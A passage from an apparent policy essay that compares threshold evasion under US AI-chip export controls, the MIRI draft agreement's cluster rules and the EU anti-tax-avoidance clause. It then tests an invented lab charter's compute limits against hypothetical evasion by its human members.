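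Within about a month, Nvidia was selling the A800 in China. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) called it the first reported American chip designed to follow the new rules. AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* described it as essentially the banned A100 with a slower connection. Nvidia said the chip met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. DatacenterDynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* reports that Nvidia cut the A100's connection speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and later cut the H100's to about 300.

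Both chips were lawful, like Japan's small aircraft carrier. But Japan had to build a smaller ship to get below its limit, while Nvidia kept the processing power and slowed only the connection. DeepSeek then trained its V3 and R1 models largely on Nvidia chips, mostly H800s and the later H20, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*. A threshold works best when getting below it requires giving up the ability that worries the drafters.

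### The 2023 revision

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test, after the bureau found that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training AI. The rule kept the performance threshold of 4,800 and added a lower one of 1,600 for data-centre chips with a performance density of at least 5.92. Density is performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a performance of 2,000 and an area of 300 mm² has a density of 6.7 and needs a licence. Spreading the same performance over 800 mm² would lower the density to 2.5 and remove the need for a licence, but the chip would probably use more energy and cost more to run.

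The density test was meant to stop companies from buying many small chips instead of a few large ones. According to Export Compliance Daily, officials said it would also catch the A800 and H800. Dropping the connection test would probably have been enough to catch the A800, since it had the same processing power as the A100.

The revision also replaced a general clause with a list. The 2022 rule had covered any item elsewhere on the control list that met the performance thresholds. Companies complained that this was burdensome, confusing and perhaps impossible to apply, so the bureau named nine product categories and added a performance test to each. Under a new notice procedure for some less powerful chips, exporters to China must notify the bureau before the first shipment under a purchase order, and the bureau has 25 days to object. A lab could use the same procedure for experiments, but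 it should require a new notice whenever a project changes, because approval of the first run could otherwise cover many later ones.

Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) interpreted the revision as a warning to chip designers against making special products for China, because "The rules will catch up." Nvidia developed three more chips that complied with the revised rules anyway, including the H20, according to Quartz. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too, and Verdict reported that Nvidia expected about $5.5 billion in writedowns.

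Nvidia had sold the H800 for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it. A company may find a few months of sales worthwhile even if it expects the rule to change. Members of a joint lab would have a stronger reason to act before a limit changes, since a training run takes about 100 days and the lab keeps the model afterward. Announcing a new limit early would strengthen that incentive. The bureau rejected a long delay before its 2022 controls took effect because Chinese buyers could have used it to stockpile equipment.

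### The chip rules in 2026

The rules have since loosened in some ways and tightened in others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences to export certain chips to China. Officials now review each application on its merits if the chip has a performance score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which is roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). An independent laboratory must check every shipment, and the Bureau also asks for a list of remote users in China and seven other places.

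Chinese companies had been able to rent chips in other countries instead of importing them, a gap that CSET pointed out in 2023. Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence to supply chips to overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computation to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

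Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule's threshold is a total performance of 12 million, at one data centre or across several that are "linked" and share work. The rule therefore covers computation split between such sites. It also covers chips exported for a permitted use and later switched to a forbidden one, even if their present owner had no part in the original sale.

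Twelve million equals about 760 H100s. Running at half their maximum 16-bit speed, these could do about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training in 100 days, three times what the MIRI draft would allow for any run. A company might also rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers. Using them together for one training run could make the data centres "linked", but running separate copies of a finished model probably wouldn't.

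The American experience is one case, and changes of government and trade disputes affected the rules as much as evasion did. It also concerns products that companies advertise, so the bureau could read about the A800 in the news, but members of a lab might never hear of a relabelled training run.

### MIRI's ban on splitting and rotating chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires any cluster of more than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility, where inspectors can monitor it. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections between machines or are networked to work together. An owner with 48 H100s therefore can't avoid monitoring by putting 16 in each of three buildings and linking them for the same job.

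If the owner doesn't link the buildings, each group of chips is within the limit. The draft therefore forbids states to break up clusters or reassign chips to avoid the requirement. Smaller groups may stay unmonitored only if nobody combines them into a larger cluster, uses them for banned training or rotates them among sites to defeat monitoring. Without the ban on rotation, an owner could move chips out of a building just before an inspection. States must also update their registers of clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, so inspectors would have records to compare.

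It can still be hard to tell evasion from ordinary business. If the owner sells 32 of the 48 chips to two unrelated companies because it needs money, the sale breaks up the cluster but has a genuine reason. Inspectors would have to ask who still controls the chips.

The draft presumes that any developer who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence, so no one has to prove the developer's purpose. This makes enforcement much easier, but it also treats an engineer who miscalculated a run like one who planned to break the limit. A lab could use a milder presumption, under which the managers of an unregistered run would have to show that it was an honest mistake.

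### The EU's general rule against tax avoidance

Article 6 of the EU's 2016 Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive, which took effect in 2019, covers arrangements that follow the wording of a tax rule but defeat its purpose. Authorities must ignore an arrangement when they calculate a company's tax if it gives the company a tax advantage that defeats the purpose of the law, getting that advantage was one of the arrangement's main purposes, and the arrangement isn't genuine. An arrangement isn't genuine to the extent that it lacks valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality. Authorities can treat several steps as one arrangement.

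The Court of Justice had developed a similar test in earlier cases. In a case from 2000, a German company exported starch products to Switzerland, collected an EU export refund and had the goods brought straight back. The company had met the formal conditions for the refund, but the Court held that it might have to repay the money if the authorities could prove it had created those conditions artificially to get the refund. In later cases on related tax directives, the Court held that authorities can't presume abuse for a whole category of companies. They have to examine each case, and the company can explain its commercial reasons.

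The test would easily catch the training run that engineers split into 13 parts, if the parts had no research purpose of their own. The ministries' year of drug research is a harder case, because the evaluators really would learn from it. The words "to the extent" could help by letting a panel allow the evaluation but forbid the ministries to keep the results. Nvidia's A800 shows the limits of the test. Nvidia clearly designed the chip to avoid needing a licence, but it could answer that the government chose the threshold and that the rule allowed exactly this kind of sale of slower chips.

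The tax clause's effect on behaviour is difficult to measure because the same directive limited deductions for interest payments and introduced rules on profits in foreign subsidiaries, and many states already had general clauses. Companies also don't announce the schemes they abandon.

### Uncertainty and the interpreter's power

The main objection to broad clauses is that people who want to obey them can't tell what they allow, and whoever interprets them gains power. The American chip rules provide some evidence of the confusion. One company warned the bureau that smaller firms would "over-comply" and stop legitimate trade because they didn't understand the 2022 controls. In a lab, a cautious manager might cancel a useful safety experiment for the same reason. The interpreter's power matters even more to states. If five members chose the panel, it could use a ban on "evasion" to block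 whatever the other four wanted to do.

Advance rulings reduce the uncertainty. Staff describe a project before they start, and the panel tells them how it would classify the work. Chip exporters can similarly ask the bureau to classify a product. A ruling should protect only the project that staff described, and every member should be able to read it, because rulings can give one party an unfair advantage. In 2024 the Court of Justice upheld a decision that Ireland must recover about €13 billion from Apple because two Irish tax rulings had given the company an unlawful advantage.

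A safe harbour is a description of work that is definitely allowed. The November chip rule has one for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. Safe harbours let people do routine work without asking permission, but evaders can tailor their work to fit the description, much as Nvidia designed the A800 chip to fall just within export limits. The lab could reduce that risk by capping the total work done under a safe harbour and keeping the right to examine what happens to the results.

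Expiry dates limit how long a bad interpretation can last and force members to review old rules. The Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but most of it stayed on the books until November 2026. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear during that time which parts were still valid. But if a limit on training has an expiry date, opponents could end it by refusing to renew it, as Hungary could have done with the original freeze on Russian assets. It would be safer for the exemptions to expire, so that anyone who wants to keep using one has to win a vote.

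### An illustrative schedule for the nine-member charter

The schedule below, like the charter, is invented for illustration. Its computation limits apply during a halt, while its deployment rules always apply.

| Activity | Test | Limit | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Training, if any weights change | Stops, except within the research allowance | Computation used and a hash of each checkpoint |
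| Fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning | Training, if any weights change | Research allowance of 10²¹ FLOP per project and 10²² for the whole lab, with new weights sealed afterwards | Data, computation and a hash of the new weights |
| Inference scaling | Ordinary decision, if weights stay the same | Average daily inference in the 90 days before the halt | Tokens and chip-hours for each project |
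| Staff use | Deployment if the model can start training runs, edit training code or act outside a sealed network; otherwise an ordinary decision | Named staff only | Permissions and actions of each agent |
| Government access | Supervised testing is free; use for state purposes is deployment; a copy of the weights needs a separate vote of seven | 30 days of testing per model, unless the panel extends it | Tasks, outputs and who read them |
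| Distillation | Sharing a dataset is deployment if it adds more than five points to a reference model on any of a fixed set of tests; training a student is also training | No data leaves before the test | Which model wrote the data and which models trained on it |
| Checkpoint retention | Keeping is an ordinary decision; running one follows the rules for use; deletion takes seven votes | Checkpoints from the halted run stay sealed until six members supply key shares | Location of every copy and each time someone unlocks it |

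Some general clauses support the table:

- **Counting together.** The lab adds up all work on a model and its copies since the halt began, including work by contractors, members and companies they control.
- **Evasion.** The panel can ignore an arrangement if avoiding a vote was one of its main purposes and it has no genuine research reason.
- **Notice.** Staff register each use of the research allowance ten days before it starts and can ask for an advance ruling.
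- **Revision.** The research allowance expires after six months unless six members renew it. The panel proposes new limits at the same time.

The panel decides doubtful cases under the default rules described earlier. It can't exempt an activity from a halt, which takes six votes.

The schedule allows the experiment on whether number lists can pass on exaggeration, because it fits within the limit for one project. Teaching the finished model to refuse dangerous requests would take six times the whole lab's allowance, so the schedule blocks that run unless six members approve it.

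The schedule also conflicts with itself. To find out whether a dataset passes on too much ability, evaluators have to train a reference model on it. If they use the 32-billion-weight student and the dataset from the earlier distillation example, the training alone exceeds the limit for one project. The drafters could raise the limit, or let evaluators use a sample of the data and accept a less reliable test.

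### First attempt: 900 safety projects

Suppose that during a halt, five members want to train the finished trillion-weight model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning. They register 900 "safety projects" of 10²¹ FLOP each and divide them among the lab, a contractor and a member's national data centre.

Since all the projects use copies of the same model, the lab counts them together, and the allowance runs out after ten projects. The staff also have to seal the new weights after each project, so none can continue from an earlier one. The five would end up with ten slightly altered models that nobody may use, each with 1/900 of the training they wanted. The panel wouldn't need the evasion clause, so it wouldn't have to judge anyone's motives.

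This protection works only if the records list every copy. If one of the five had secretly copied the weights before the halt, it could do all the training in its own data centre. The schedule would forbid that, but members would need chip inspections like those in the MIRI draft to detect it, and a state might refuse to open a military data centre to eight others.

### Second attempt: a 60-day "evaluation"

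The five could instead leave the weights unchanged. Suppose the halt lasts 60 days and the staff normally generate 100 billion tokens a day with the finished model. The five use their majority to spend the whole allowance on an evaluation of how well the model solves programming problems. By the end of the halt, the model has written 6 trillion tokens, and the lab keeps the successful solutions. After the halt, engineers use those solutions to train the successor.

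The schedule doesn't stop evaluators from keeping the model's answers. The weights never change, inference stays within its limit, and the model works on a sealed network. The data never leaves the lab, so the distillation test doesn't apply. The panel could try to use the evasion clause, but the evaluators have a genuine research reason, and they need to keep the answers so that others can check their results.

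A new clause could ban training on anything the model wrote during a halt, but it would achieve little because the chips reserved for the successor could generate another 6 trillion tokens in about four days. The engineers would benefit more from what they learn from the model than from the text it wrote. Its answers would show them which problems are hard enough to be useful for training, and they could type its suggestions for better methods into the training code themselves. The rule on staff use would not prevent this because it covers only what the model can do directly.

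At the rate of progress in methods assumed earlier, 60 days of research cuts the computation needed for the same result by about 16%. The successor had 50 days of training left when the halt began and would need about 42 after it. The halt would still delay the successor by about 52 days, or 48 if the stored solutions save another four. To keep the full 60-day delay, the members would also have to stop research into better methods, and the schedule has no test to distinguish that research from the safety work they want to continue.
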